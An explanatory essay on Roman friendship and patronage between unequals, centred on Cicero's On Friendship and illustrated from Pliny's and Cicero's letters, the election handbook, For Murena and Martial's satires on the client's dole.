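# Roman amicitia, patronage and friendship between social unequals

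## What did Romans mean by a friend, a patron and a client?

Romans used *amicitia*, the Latin word for friendship, for the affection of intimates, alliances between politicians, and ties between people of very different wealth and standing. Each party to such a tie was the other's *amicus*, or friend. Patronage (*clientela*) was a lasting personal exchange of different kinds of goods and services between people of unequal status. The more powerful party, the patron (*patronus*), protected, advised and advanced the client (*cliens*), who owed the patron respect, attendance and support. The two relations overlapped so much that historians still dispute whether "friend" was sometimes only a polite word for "client". Writers from Cicero in the first century BC to Francis Bacon in the seventeenth century AD asked what people in such unequal ties owed each other, and how the stronger party could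 tell affection from flattery.

### Rank and the need for connections

Roman officials held a regular census that graded citizens by wealth and status, as Konstan explains in *Friendship and Patronage*. Senators ranked highest, a few hundred men who had held, or might hold, the great offices of state. Below them were the equestrians, or knights, who were rich citizens outside the Senate, and then the decurions, who sat on town councils. Most citizens had none of these ranks. The poorest were the proletarians, whose only wealth was their children. Slaves were not citizens. If a Roman citizen formally freed a slave, the freedman became a citizen too, but the law bound him to his former owner as his patron.

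At the end of the first century AD, the senator Pliny wrote to Firmus, a man from his home town, offering him a gift of 300,000 sesterces so that he could qualify for equestrian rank (*The Letters of the Younger Pliny, First Series*). Pliny says that Firmus's seat on the town council shows he is worth 100,000 sesterces, and equestrian rank required 400,000.

People did rise in status, though they usually needed help from someone above them. Lampe argues in *Paul, Patrons, and Clients* that most inhabitants of the empire defined their social position by their ties to people above and below them much more than by class. Slaves felt little solidarity with other slaves, or poor citizens with other poor citizens, and a man was more likely to identify himself by his household or the senator who looked after him. A freedman with a household and slaves of his own still answered to a patron, who might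 have a more powerful patron himself. Clients were not always poor. The poet Martial, who complained memorably about his patrons, was an equestrian.

Romans put up with patronage because it provided help they could not easily get elsewhere. Republican Rome had no police force to investigate a theft, and nobody sold insurance against fire or illness. A patron gave legal advice and spoke in court without a fee, although by the late Republic the law had grown complicated enough that litigants often went to specialists instead. Lampe adds that banking was rudimentary, so even great landowners short of cash turned to friends, patrons or clients for a loan. Lenders wanted security, and Verboven's *The Economy of Friends* (2002) shows how often a borrower's friends provided it by guaranteeing his loan.

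Romans also used connections in legal disputes. Book 13 of Cicero's *Letters to his Friends*, a collection of recommendations, includes one for an equestrian, Titius Strabo. A man in northern Italy owed Strabo money, and a magistrate in Rome had referred the case for trial in that province. Cicero asked its governor, Marcus Brutus, to handle the matter personally and help Strabo's freedman recover the money on the best terms possible, so far as Brutus thought it fair. Roman governors regularly received such letters, which a modern judge would reject, and creditors without connections had to pursue their debts without such help.

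### The words

Romans believed that patronage was as old as their city. In Plutarch's *Romulus* (1914), the founder divided the nobles from the multitude and named the nobles patrons, "that is to say, protectors", and the others clients, "that is to say, dependants". In historical times, people acquired a patron in two main ways. A freed slave had one automatically, and a freeborn person usually chose one, which in Latin was called giving oneself into another's *fides*.

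*Fides* means good faith, which involves keeping one's word and being reliable to one's dependants. Both sides owed it, though more depended on the patron's. Three other words go with it. A *beneficium* is a favour freely given. The giver has no contract and no right to a fixed repayment, but both parties expect some return. The historian Livy has the Senate tell a Thracian king that the Roman people's favours are free, and that Romans would rather leave the price in the recipients' hearts than collect it on the spot. An *officium* is a service or duty owed because of a relationship, such as a son's to his father or a freedman's to his patron. *Gratia* is both the gratitude that a favour earns and the credit or influence that the giver gains from it. Verboven treats these values as a single "moral matrix" and holds that friendship and patronage shared it.

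Two short letters of 46 BC show the whole vocabulary in use. Servius Sulpicius Rufus was then governing Achaia, in southern Greece. Cicero's friend Avianius had a household and property there, at Sicyon, but was away in Asia Minor, and his freedman Hammonius was looking after his affairs. In the first letter Cicero asks Sulpicius to protect the property and also to support Hammonius for his own sake. Hammonius had shown remarkable fidelity (*fides*) to his patron Avianius. He had also done Cicero valuable services (*officia*) at a time of great distress, with as much devotion, Cicero says, "as though I had myself liberated him".

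Sulpicius granted the request, and this favour was a *beneficium*. In the second letter Cicero reports that Hammonius has written with profuse thanks in his own name and his patron's. He describes Avianius as *magnis meis beneficiis devinctus*, bound to him by great favours, and as almost the most grateful (*gratissimus*) of all the people who seem to owe him anything. He calls those whom Sulpicius helps on his account *amici mei*, "my friends". After giving his word that both men are grateful, he uses the same letter to ask Sulpicius to see that they settle any remaining business before his term ends.

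The word *cliens* occurs in neither letter. Cicero rarely uses it, though in the same book he applies it to a man named Gemellus, who had become a citizen of Patrae. But he extends *amicitia* far down the social scale. For example, he asks the governor, Sulpicius, to admit another freedman, Anchialus, to his friendship.

### Saller's three marks of patronage

Since Roman usage settles so little, historians have looked for a definition that does not depend on it. Most either adopt or argue with the one in Saller's *Personal Patronage under the Early Empire* (1982), which he took from anthropologists who had studied patrons in the modern Mediterranean. In this definition, patronage involves a reciprocal exchange of goods and services. The relationship is personal and lasts for some time, which separates it from a sale in the market. It is also asymmetrical, because the parties differ in status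 and give each other different kinds of things. This asymmetry, in Saller's words, "sets patronage off from friendship between equals".

Roman friendship involved lasting exchange as much as patronage did. In *Beyond Laelius*, Rollinger (2017) finds a fairly settled list of services that Roman friends expected of each other. He quotes part of it from Cicero's *On Duties* (2.56), which says that generous men ransom captives from brigands, take over their friends' debts, help them marry off their daughters and help them make or enlarge a fortune. Friends were also supposed to maintain the friendship over years through dinners, morning calls and, when one of them was abroad, letters written only to express continued affection.

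This leaves inequality as the feature that distinguishes patronage. One party stands higher and can give things that the other could never give back in kind. A difference in what the parties exchange is not enough, because two senators of the same standing might trade a speech in court for a loan.

The Romans inherited the difficulty of reconciling friendship with inequality. Aristotle quotes a rhyming Greek saying, *philotês isotês* ("friendship is equality"), which Konstan renders as "amity is parity". But in the *Nicomachean Ethics* (8.7) he also accepted friendships with a superior, such as those between father and son or ruler and subject. He thought a kind of equality arose in them if the better party received more love than he gave. Cicero, in his dialogue *On Friendship*, also assumed that friends might differ in rank.

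Pliny's gift to Firmus shows how awkward it can be to apply the definition to real people. The two had gone to school together and shared quarters when young, so their tie was personal and old. Pliny, a senator, gave Firmus, a town councillor, 300,000 sesterces. In return he expected Firmus to remember the favour, and he remarked that people should guard an honour all the more carefully when it came from a friend's kindness. Pliny was a patron by all three of Saller's marks, but he writes only of friendship, and nothing in the letter suggests that he was pretending.

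Both descriptions can be true of the same relationship. Saller's marks classify a relationship by what an observer can see pass between the parties, regardless of whether they liked each other, while *amicus* was the word the parties chose for themselves. Saller also warns that although men of varying status could all be *amici*, a single code of conduct did not necessarily govern them all. A consul and the poet at the bottom of his table might use the same word but expect quite different things from the relationship.

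### From Republic to Empire

Under the Republic (traditionally 509 to 27 BC), many great families competed for office, and a client or junior friend could look for help among them. Lampe holds that a noble's political power depended largely on how many supporters he could count on, although he grants that nobody knows how far patrons controlled their clients' votes. Rollinger thinks earlier scholars vastly overstated the role of both friendship and clientage in Republican politics. The growth of electoral bribery in the second century BC somewhat supports his view, since a candidate has little reason to buy votes he already controls.

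Julius Caesar's victory in the civil war changed the situation abruptly, as Cicero's letters of recommendation show. His friend Lyso, a Greek from Patrae, had taken the losing side. As governor, Sulpicius could protect Lyso's property, but Cicero still feared for Lyso every day because, as he put it, "everything was in the power of one man". Cicero could go back to asking for ordinary favours only after Lyso's hosts at Rome had won Lyso a pardon from Caesar.

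Caesar's heir Augustus made one-man rule permanent from 27 BC. The noble families gradually lost their political power, and clientage became mainly a social and economic arrangement. Saller showed that the exchange between patrons and clients continued in much the same way into the third century AD, whereas older historians had supposed that clientage withered as the emperors built up a bureaucracy. The main difference was that the emperor was now a patron whom no private person could rival.

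Pliny's letters show what this meant for a man of high rank. He could make Firmus an equestrian with his own money, but he had to petition the emperor Trajan to make another friend, Voconius Romanus, a senator. Friends could therefore use their access to the ruler to help each other, or to honor the dead. Pliny praises Titinius Capito for using his friendship with the emperor to get permission to put up a statue of a dead nobleman in the Forum. The emperor's own circle was called the "Friends of Caesar", and Pliny recalls how alarming it was, as a young advocate, to appear in court against some of them. Poets also looked to the emperor. Konstan notes that Juvenal even said only the emperor still supported them.

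### The writers, in order of time

European readers of later centuries knew this world largely through a few Latin books. Williams, in *Reading Roman Friendship*, gives most of the credit to Cicero's *On Friendship*, which the twelfth-century monk Aelred of Rievaulx took as the starting point for a Christian treatise, and to which Renaissance scholars turned more consistently than to Aristotle. These are the principal authors and their dates, several of them approximate:

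- **44 BC**: Cicero writes *On Friendship*, a dialogue that he sets in 129 BC, and *On Duties*.
- **c. 35–19 BC**: Horace, a freedman's son and a friend of Augustus's adviser Maecenas, publishes his *Satires* and the first book of his *Epistles*.
- **c. 7 BC**: Dionysius of Halicarnassus, a Greek historian at Rome, describes the duties of patrons and clients.
- **c. AD 30**: Valerius Maximus collects stories of loyal friends.
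- **c. AD 60**: Seneca, tutor and then minister to the emperor Nero, writes *On Favours* (*De beneficiis*).
- **c. AD 85–130**: Martial and Juvenal satirise patrons and clients, Pliny publishes his letters, and Plutarch writes *How to Tell a Flatterer from a Friend*.
- **1513**: Niccolò Machiavelli, a dismissed Florentine official, writes *The Prince*.
- **1528**: Baldassare Castiglione, a diplomat, publishes *The Book of the Courtier*.
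- **1580**: Michel de Montaigne publishes his essay on friendship.
- **1625**: Francis Bacon, formerly Lord Chancellor of England, publishes the final version of his essay "Of Friendship", with examples drawn from Roman rulers and their favourites.

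## What did Cicero say friends of unequal rank owe each other?

Cicero's main advice to unequal friends, in sections 69 to 73 of *On Friendship*, is that the friend of higher standing should treat the lower one as an equal and help him to rise. The lower friend should not resent the difference or keep mentioning the services he has done. This advice depends on Cicero's view of friendship, and the speaker who gives it had himself been the less eminent of two famous friends.

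### The dialogue and its speaker

Cicero wrote *On Friendship* in 44 BC, after Caesar's murder, and dedicated it to Atticus, a rich equestrian who had kept out of public life. James Reid, who edited it as *Laelius de Amicitia* in 1889, dated it to June. Cicero wrote it after *On Divination* appeared and mentioned it in *On Duties*, which he finished that November, but he was travelling in July and August and busy with *On Duties* in the autumn. Reid adds that it was a gloomy time for Cicero, whose political hopes after Caesar's death had already collapsed.

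Cicero's *De Amicitia* (1923, translated by William Falconer) is set in 129 BC, a few days after the sudden death of Scipio Aemilianus, also called Africanus, the general who destroyed Carthage. People suspect murder. Fannius and Scaevola visit their father-in-law, Gaius Laelius, who was Scipio's closest friend, and ask him to talk about friendship. In the preface, Cicero says that he heard about this conversation from Scaevola as a young man, when Rome was discussing how Sulpicius, a tribune, and Pompeius, a consul, had gone from intimate friends to deadly enemies. He says he memorised the main points and set them out in his own way. He also had Greek models. Reid cites the Roman writer Aulus Gellius, who reported that Cicero very freely imitated a book on friendship by Aristotle's pupil Theophrastus.

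Laelius and Scipio were not quite equals. Laelius lost one election for the consulship despite Scipio's support, and became consul only in 140 BC. Scipio was consul twice, though Laelius says Scipio never sought the office. Reid cites a passage in Cicero's *On the Republic* where Laelius reveres Scipio as a god, while Scipio looks up to Laelius, the older man, as a parent. But in public life Scipio stood far higher. When Laelius explains how a great man should treat his lesser friends, he is describing how Scipio treated people like Laelius. He also says that most of his views on friendship were Scipio's.

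Laelius defines friendship (20) as "accord in all things, human and divine, conjoined with mutual goodwill and affection". It joins two people, or at most a few, and unlike kinship it cannot exist without goodwill. He also says that it exists only between good men (18). The Stoics, a Greek school of philosophers, held that only the wise are good, but Laelius thinks no mortal has ever reached the wisdom they described. He prefers to call people good if they have shown loyalty, uprightness, fairness and generosity in ordinary life.

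This definition includes nothing about wealth or office, so in principle a poor man could meet it. But Laelius's examples of good men, such as Fabricius and Curius, were all consuls. He also separates true friendship from the common sort, which he admits is pleasant and useful (22). He finishes his advice on inequality before he says, at section 76, that he is coming down from the friendships of the wise to ordinary ones. So Cicero evidently thought that friends of unequal standing could have the best kind of friendship.

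### Affection and need

Romans of modest rank had reason to want powerful friends. In Cicero's *De Amicitia* (26), Laelius therefore asks whether people long for friendship out of weakness and want, so that each can get from the other what he cannot provide for himself. He accepts that friends exchange favours, but he thinks friendship has an older and finer cause in human nature.

He first argues from language, since *amicitia* comes from *amor*, love. He then points out that people often gain advantages from someone by pretending to be his friend. Real friendship contains no pretence, so gaining advantages cannot be what makes it friendship. Animals love their young, and parents and children love each other, without calculating what they will gain. Laelius says a similar love arises when we meet someone whose character suits our own and seem to see in him a "lamp of uprightness and virtue".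 We can even feel this for people who are no use to us. Romans remembered Fabricius and Curius with affection, though nobody living had seen them. They had no great hatred for Pyrrhus, a king who had invaded Italy, because he was honourable, but they detested Hannibal for his cruelty.

Laelius next argues that friendship does not come from need, because if it did, the people with the fewest resources would be best suited to it. Instead, he says, a man secure in his own virtue and wisdom stands out most for seeking out and keeping friends. Finally, he argues that a friendship that depended on advantages would end when they did, but true friendships last for ever because they come from nature, which does not change (32).

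Not all of this is convincing. The cases of Fabricius and Pyrrhus show that people can warm to someone who will never help them, but admiration for a dead consul goes only one way, and friendship has to be mutual. The claim about self-reliant men is an observation by a rich former consul about people like himself. Later (46) Laelius mentions some Greeks who held that people should seek friends for protection and help. They concluded that the poor look for friends more than the rich do, women more than men, and the unfortunate more than the prosperous. He thinks this absurd, but it was probably right about who looked for powerful connections at Rome. If he replied that these people wanted protection, not true friendship, he would make his theory true by definition, and it would explain little about most of the ties that Romans called *amicitia*.

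Falconer's English translation makes the speaker's social rank more obvious than the Latin does. In section 31, Falconer has Laelius say that "men of our class" are generous without putting their favours out at interest. In the Latin text of Cicero's *Laelius de Amicitia* that Charles Bennett edited in 1897, Laelius says only that "we" are generous. Falconer's addition is a reasonable guess about who "we" were, since Laelius had been a consul and both of his listeners later became consuls.

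In Cicero's *De Amicitia* (30), Laelius offers his own friendship with Scipio Africanus as proof. He asks, "Now what need did Africanus have of me?" and answers that neither man needed the other. He admired Scipio's virtue, Scipio thought fairly well of his character, and their affection grew as they spent time together. Many great advantages followed, but neither had begun to love the other in the hope of gaining them.

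In section 51 he appears to take this back, saying he is inclined to think that it is not good for friends never to need anything. He asks how he could have shown his devotion if Scipio had never needed his advice or help, at home or on campaign. A footnote here in Falconer's edition of Cicero's *De Amicitia* refers the reader back to section 30. The two passages clash as badly in Latin as in English, because Cicero uses closely related words for "needing" in both (*indigens* and *eguisset*).

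The two passages are consistent if the first is about why the friendship began and the second is about what the friends did once they had it. Laelius supports this reading. In section 30 he is discussing how their love began, and he ends section 51 by saying that advantage follows friendship, not the other way round. Falconer's note on section 30 also recalls the Stoic distinction that the wise man needs nothing, though many things are advisable for him to have. In the same way, Scipio could have managed without Laelius and still have had plenty of use for him.

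This works well enough for two rich senators. It is harder to apply to a man who first called on a senator because he needed a speaker in court. Cicero's theory does allow such a man to become a true friend, because Laelius grants that receiving a kindness strengthens love (29). But in his case the need came first, and Laelius gives no example of a friendship that started that way. Laelius's own example is also rather one-sided. He recalls that Scipio needed him (51), but he does not mention there what he got from Scipio, who supported him for the consulship and gave up a friendship with Quintus Pompeius on Laelius's account (77).

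Section 51 suggests how the weaker friend could give as well as receive. If the stronger friend never needed anything, the weaker could only receive. But a friend could use things other than wealth and office, and the first one Laelius mentions is advice. A great man who sincerely asked a humbler friend for his opinion gave him a way to be of service.

### Why friends should not keep accounts

Laelius then considers how far affection should go (56–60). He reports three limits that people commonly propose, and he rejects all of them.

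One view is that we should feel towards a friend exactly as we feel towards ourselves. Laelius objects that we do many things for friends that we would never do for ourselves, such as pleading with someone unworthy or attacking an opponent more fiercely than would be decent in our own cause. Good men also give up advantages so that their friends can have them.

Another view is that our goodwill should match our friends' goodwill to us in every respect. In Falconer's translation (on Perseus), Laelius calls this "a very close and petty accounting" that requires an exact balance of credits and debits. The Latin also uses the language of accounting. Laelius speaks of calling friendship *ad calculos*, "to the pebbles", and Bennett's note explains that Romans used pebbles as counters for doing sums. Laelius says true friendship is richer than that, and true friends do not watch anxiously in case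 they give more than they have received. He compares them to someone measuring grain who need not worry if a little spills or overfills the measure.

Cicero's view that friends shouldn't count services lets a much poorer friend accept more than he can ever repay and keep his self-respect. If friends had to exchange equal services, taking Pliny's money would have made Firmus his debtor and permanently ended their friendship.

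But if friends keep no account of favours, the weaker friend has no record to point to when he has given more. He may have attended a great man for years, canvassed for him and run his errands, and got very little for it, yet by Cicero's standards he behaves badly if he mentions what he has done. Going without a return is also harder for a poor man than for a rich one, because he might depend on it for his living.

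Cicero still expects friends to take care to give something back. Laelius says in section 49 that nothing is more delightful than the return of goodwill and the exchange of devoted services. In section 32 he hopes that friends will be equal in affection, and readier to deserve a favour than to ask for one. This is consistent with section 58, where he rejects equal goodwill only as a limit, a point at which a friend stops giving because the other has not kept up. He wants friends to compete in generosity. Aristotle wanted the better party to receive more love than he gave, whereas Cicero asks for equal love on both sides and accepts that the friends will remain unequal in other ways.

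The last proposal is that a friend should value a man as highly as the man values himself. Laelius thinks it the worst of the three, because some people are too dejected or have too little hope of improving their fortunes. A friend should work as hard as he can to rouse them and give them better hopes, rather than accept their low opinion of themselves. Cicero does not mention rank here, but the point applies especially to someone whom everybody else looks down on. He returns to it when he discusses friends who feel slighted.

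Laelius also passes on Scipio's disgust at an old saying that we should love as if we might one day hate. A man who thinks like this, he says, must want his friend to do wrong as often as possible, to have something to hold against him. It would be better to choose friends more carefully. Laelius's own limit on friendship is very loose: if both friends are of good character, they should share all their plans and wishes, short of doing something truly disgraceful for each other (61).

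### What the higher and the lower friend should do

Laelius then turns to inequality itself in section 69, which begins *maximum est in amicitia parem esse inferiori*. Konstan translates this as "it is crucial to be a peer to one's inferior", which is close to the Latin. Falconer writes that superior and inferior "should stand on an equality", as though the duty fell on both. Evelyn Shuckburgh, in his translation of Cicero's *On Friendship, or Laelius*, has "put yourself on a level with your friend", which leaves out the friend's lower rank. In the Latin, Laelius is plainly talking to the superior, who has to act first because only he can.

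Cicero gives the example of Scipio, who was pre-eminent in "our set", as Laelius calls it, but never put himself above Philus, Rupilius or Mummius, or above friends of a lower rank. Scipio treated his brother Quintus Maximus as a superior because Maximus was older, even though Maximus was by no means his equal. He also wanted all his friends to gain standing through him.

Scipio's equality with his friends lay in how he behaved towards them and what he did for them. He did not pretend to have no advantages, and none of them forgot that he had conquered Carthage. Laelius tells everyone to follow his example (70) by sharing any advantage in virtue, intellect or fortune with those closest to them. A man whose parents are humble or whose relatives are poor should increase their means and bring them honour. He should be like the sons of gods and kings in legend who grew up as servants among shepherds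 and still loved the shepherds after learning who their real fathers were.

In section 71 of Cicero's *De Amicitia*, Laelius says that the friend of lower standing should not be distressed because the other surpasses him in intellect, fortune or position. He complains that many such people are always grumbling or even reproaching their friends, especially if they can point to a service that took them some trouble. He finds people who reproach others with their services very disagreeable, and says that the recipient should remember a service while the person who did it should not bring it up.

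This last rule also protects the lower friend. Laelius brings it in while criticising inferiors, but he words it for anyone who gives or receives a favour. A great man must therefore remember, without a reminder, what a humble friend has done for him. If the great man did the favour, he must not keep reminding his friend of it, which could easily humiliate him. In a note, Falconer compares Seneca's *On Favours* (2.10.4), where the law of a favour is that the giver should forget it at once and the receiver never should.

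The rule is weak because it depends on the other person's memory. A superior can forget without penalty, but an inferior who complains has broken the rule. Laelius does allow friends to let a friendship lapse if one of them behaves badly, and he quotes Cato's advice to unstitch it instead of tearing it apart (76). But a dependent friend who did this would also lose the superior's help.

In section 72 Laelius returns to the superior, who should not only lower himself but also, in a way, lift up those below him. Some people make friendship unpleasant by imagining that their friends look down on them. Laelius says, rather harshly, that this rarely happens except to those who think they deserve it. Yet he tells the superior to cure them of the idea, by actions as well as words. This is the same duty as in section 59, where a friend has to help a man think better of himself.

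Laelius sets two limits on how much help the superior should give (73). The first is what the giver can manage. However eminent you are, he says, you cannot bring all your friends to the highest offices. Scipio could make Publius Rupilius consul, but not his brother Lucius. (The English text on Perseus has Rutilius, but the Latin has Rupilius.) The second limit is what the friend can bear. Even if you could give someone any honour you liked, you would have to consider whether he was up to it.

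Lucius Rupilius is an example of the first limit, since Laelius says only that Scipio's influence could not win him the consulship, not that he was unfit for it. Laelius gives no example of the second limit, what the friend can bear, which is more troublesome. The limit is sensible, because a man promoted beyond his abilities may ruin himself and harm others. But the superior judges what his friend can bear, so a patron who did not want to help could always decide that his friend could bear very little. The only check Laelius offers comes two sections later (75), where he warns that our fondness for friends should not stand in the way of their important interests. He is thinking there of someone too attached to let a friend go away on business, and he does not connect the warning with promotions.

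### How large a gap did Cicero have in mind?

The men named in section 69 as Scipio's inferiors were not far below him in rank. Philus was consul in 136 BC and Publius Rupilius in 132. Spurius Mummius never became consul, but his brother Lucius was the general who destroyed Corinth. The brother whom Scipio treated as his superior had also been consul. At the end of the dialogue (101), Laelius names Philus, Rupilius and Mummius among the contemporaries with whom he and Scipio shared an especially warm affection. All these men were less distinguished than Scipio, who had won two great wars, but few Romans would have called them lowly.

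Much of the advice in sections 69 to 72 also makes most sense among senators. Rising means winning office, and the example of successful help is a consulship. Laelius says in section 34 that rivalry for office and glory has turned the closest friends into the worst enemies, even among the best men. In section 54 he adds that people with pleasant manners often change when they come to power, despise their old friends and take up new ones. Advice that the more successful man should not show off and the others should not sulk would suit a group of ambitious men of similar age, one of whom had done far better than the rest.

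After the three named men, Cicero has Laelius mention Scipio's friends "of a lower rank" (*inferioris ordinis*) as a separate group, without naming any of them. He may have meant men like the satirist Lucilius, whom Konstan describes as an independently wealthy friend of the Scipios who kept out of politics. The poets mentioned in the dialogue ranked lower still. Laelius calls the tragedian Pacuvius his guest and friend (24), and the comic playwright Terence his *familiaris*, or intimate (89). Terence may have come to Rome as a slave. The biographer Suetonius says he did, and Konstan thinks it at least plausible from his surname Afer, "the African". Terence had reason to be grateful to the group, since he was chosen to put on a play at the funeral of Scipio's father.

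A friendship between Scipio, a consul, and Terence, a former slave, would have tested the rules well. But Laelius mentions Terence only to quote his verses, and does not say whether or how Scipio treated him as an equal.

The dialogue does not discuss clients as such. The word *cliens* never appears, and *patronus* occurs only once (25), when Scaevola calls Laelius an advocate of justice. The nearest thing to a follower is Blossius of Cumae, a guest-friend of Scaevola's family, whom Laelius condemns for his unconditional obedience to the tribune Tiberius Gracchus. The only people of servile status whom Laelius discusses are nurses and the slaves who took boys to school (74). He argues that we should choose our friends as adults, because otherwise these people would have the strongest claim on our affection, as those we have known longest. He says we should not neglect them but should regard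 them in an entirely different way. They evidently did not count as friends, even if a grown man was fond of his old nurse. The shepherds in section 70 keep their foster-sons' love, but Laelius uses them to teach a lesson about parents and relatives.

In Konstan's view, Cicero takes class differences for granted but does not dismiss friendships across them as inauthentic. That seems right for the lower-ranking friends in section 69, and it fits Cicero's letters, where he recommends freedmen to a governor's friendship. The dialogue cannot show how the rules worked between a great man and someone who depended on him for food or legal protection. Cicero's principle is broad enough to include such people, but he took nearly all his examples from the top of Roman society.

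### Cicero as Laelius, Pompey as Scipio

Cicero had tried this model with a living man, Pompey, eighteen years earlier. In December 63 BC, at the end of his consulship, he sent a long account of his achievements to Pompey, who was commanding an army in the East. *Letter III*, a commentary on Cicero's answer, explains that Pompey sent back a short, unsympathetic letter and wrote to the Senate without praising Cicero. Cicero replied in April 62 BC (*Letters to his Friends* 5.7).

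Cicero tells Pompey that nothing pleases him so much as knowing that he has done his duty by others. If they sometimes fail to respond in kind, he is quite content to have done more services (*officia*) than he has received. He then says openly that he had expected some congratulation, for the sake of their relationship and of the republic. He predicts that when Pompey comes home, he will see how wisely and bravely Cicero has acted. Cicero says that Pompey, a much greater man than Africanus, will then readily accept him, a man not much less than Laelius, as his associate in politics and in friendship.

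Cicero falls short of the standards of *On Friendship* here. He is the lesser man, and he does what Laelius finds so disagreeable in inferiors by bringing up his services and complaining of a slight. He also claims not to mind about the balance while telling Pompey which of them has done more. But Pompey had broken the rules first. Under section 71, he should have remembered Cicero's services without prompting, and under section 72, he should have noticed that his friend felt slighted and done something about it.

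The comparison was still clever, because it let Cicero concede that Pompey had more glory while claiming a place beside him as an adviser and ally instead of a follower. The gap in rank was again fairly small, since both men had been consuls.

Pompey did not play Scipio's role. In 58 BC he failed to protect Cicero when the tribune Clodius drove him into exile. In section 64, Laelius says that true friendships are very hard to find among politicians, and asks where you would find a man who puts his friend's advancement before his own. Bennett had no doubt that Cicero wrote this with Pompey in mind.

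## What did patrons and clients exchange, and what could be enforced?

Clients gave patrons their time, their company in public and, at elections, their votes. In return they hoped for legal help, introductions, loans, dinners and, under the emperors, small sums of cash. A client could hardly ever sue for these benefits, and a patron could rarely sue for a client's services unless the client was his own freedman. Candidates for office kept careful count of favours, although Laelius, in Cicero's dialogue on friendship, tells friends not to.

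### A client's day

The day began with the *salutatio*, or morning call. Clients crossed the city around dawn, wearing the toga, the formal dress of a citizen, and greeted the patron in the main hall of his house. They called him *dominus* ("sir") and sometimes *rex* ("king"). As Lampe describes it, they then went with him to the Forum, to the baths and on his visits. They walked behind his sedan chair and clapped when he spoke in public. A large following showed how many people a man could provide for, and some patrons went into debt to have one.

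Martial tells his patron Candidus (3.46) that he will send his freedman instead of coming himself. Martial can hardly keep up behind the litter, but the freedman can carry it. He will also elbow people out of the way and, when Candidus pleads a case, bellow "bravo" three times where Martial would stay silent. Candidus asks whether Martial will do nothing for him as a friend. Martial replies that he will do whatever a freedman can't.

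Parker, in *Patronage of Letters in the Early Roman Empire*, warns against reading such poems as autobiography. Martial's pose as a beggar had Greek precedents, and he surely exaggerated his duties. Much of what historians know about the client's round of duties comes from him and Juvenal, who both wrote from the inferior's point of view. But Cicero's contemporaries seriously describe much the same round, so the two poets did not invent it.

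Patrons helped less regularly than clients did. A patron provided legal help, loans and the use of his connections. He occasionally gave a dinner or some clothing and, very rarely, a farm or free lodging. Nobody had fixed how many morning visits earned a client a speech in court.

### Attendance in an election year

Marcus Cicero stood for the consulship in 64 BC. The *Handbook on Electioneering* is a pamphlet of advice written as a letter to him from his younger brother, Quintus. Philip Freeman translated it as Quintus Cicero's *How to Win an Election* (2012). Some scholars think someone else wrote it, perhaps in the following century. In either case, the author, called Quintus here for convenience, knew Roman politics intimately.

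Quintus tells Marcus that the word "friend" has a wider meaning in an election campaign than in the rest of life (16). It covers anyone who shows the candidate some goodwill, pays him attention or often comes to his house, so a man could become his friend just by attending the morning call. Quintus lists clients separately, with fellow tribesmen, neighbours, freedmen and slaves (17). He says Marcus should take trouble over all of them because nearly all the talk that makes a man's public reputation starts at home. The Latin word for "talk" covers both good and bad, though Freeman translates it as "destructive rumor".

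Quintus then sorts a candidate's attendants by how much time they give (34–37). Callers (*salutatores*) come to the house in the morning, and many visit several candidates. Quintus suggests thanking them warmly, praising them to their friends and, if one seems insincere, pretending not to notice. Escorts (*deductores*) walk down to the Forum with the candidate, who should leave at regular times so that a crowd can gather. Constant followers (*adsectatores*) stay with him all day. Some of these are volunteers, and Marcus should tell them that he will be in their debt for ever. He should simply demand attendance from those who already owe him something. Those who are too old or too busy to come should send someone close to them instead.

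Marcus had earned many of these debts by defending people in court. Quintus wants those men to appear beside him, since some owe him their property, some their honour and some their lives (38). Marcus had defended them without charge, a detail in the Latin that Freeman leaves out. Quintus argues that they will never have a better time to thank him, and that they should do it by attending. He even recommends giving each man a specific task, and telling him that Marcus has never troubled him before because he was saving up the debt for this occasion (20). Twenty years later, Marcus had Laelius say that people who bring up their own services are disagreeable. But it was hard to win an election without such reminders, particularly for a man with no consuls among his ancestors.

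In November 63 BC, while consul, Cicero defended Lucius Murena, who had just been elected consul for the next year. The prosecutors included Cato, a strict Stoic, and Servius Sulpicius, who had lost to Murena and who later, as governor of Achaia, looked after the freedman Hammonius at Cicero's request. They accused Murena of bribery, partly because large crowds had met him and followed him around. Cato asked why anyone needed an escort at all.

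Cicero says in *For Murena* (70) that men of small means can earn or repay favours from senators only by working for them and walking with them when they stand for office. In the Latin, senators and knights do enough if they call at the candidate's house, sometimes come down to the Forum and take one turn around a public hall. Following a candidate all day is for humbler friends who have no business to attend to. The English translation on Perseus is confusing here because it seems to mean that poorer friends do enough if they escort a candidate now and then.

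He then asks Cato not to take this away from people who "hope for everything from us" (71, in the translation on Perseus). They ask senators to plead for them, stand bail for them and invite them home, he says, but they cannot do the same in return. Their own votes are worth little, and they have no influence over anyone else's. This was because Romans elected consuls by voting in groups that gave the rich far more weight, and the result was often settled before the poorest groups had their turn. A poor man could therefore do more for a candidate by being seen with him for weeks than by voting for him.

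Cicero was defending a client, so he had good reason to describe a suspicious-looking crowd as a grateful one. He also makes the followers sound lucky to have someone to follow, but they were not necessarily destitute. According to a paper for CAMWS, an association of classicists, the people Cicero describes as having modest means in this speech include many more citizens than the English word "poor" suggests. The paper also notes that these people were angry with Sulpicius, who had demanded and won a stiffer penalty for common citizens involved in electoral corruption.

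The Romans tried to separate gratitude from pay by law. A Fabian law limited the number of escorts, though Cicero says that the poor resisted it and that no penalty could stop them from coming. The Senate had also resolved that hiring men to meet or follow a candidate broke the law against bribery. Cicero accepts this and challenges the prosecution to prove that anyone had paid Murena's followers. That would have been hard to prove, because a man who walked behind Murena because Murena had once lent him money was doing nothing illegal.

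### How much was the dole worth?

Under the emperors, patrons openly gave their followers money. This dole was called the *sportula*, or "little basket". It was originally a basket of food, but by Martial's time, in the later first century AD, it was often cash. The usual sum was 100 *quadrantes*, or 6.25 sesterces. Martial also mentions a more generous dole of three denarii, or 12 sesterces.

By Lampe's figures, a dole of 25 asses would buy twelve and a half loaves of bread or six litres of good wine. Tacitus (*Annals* 1.17) has mutinous legionaries complain in AD 14 that their lives are worth ten asses a day. The emperor Domitian later raised a legionary's pay from 900 to 1,200 sesterces a year, or about 13 asses a day. So one dole was worth two and a half days of a legionary's pay before Domitian's raise and nearly two days after it. A client who collected it every day would have had about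 2,280 sesterces a year.

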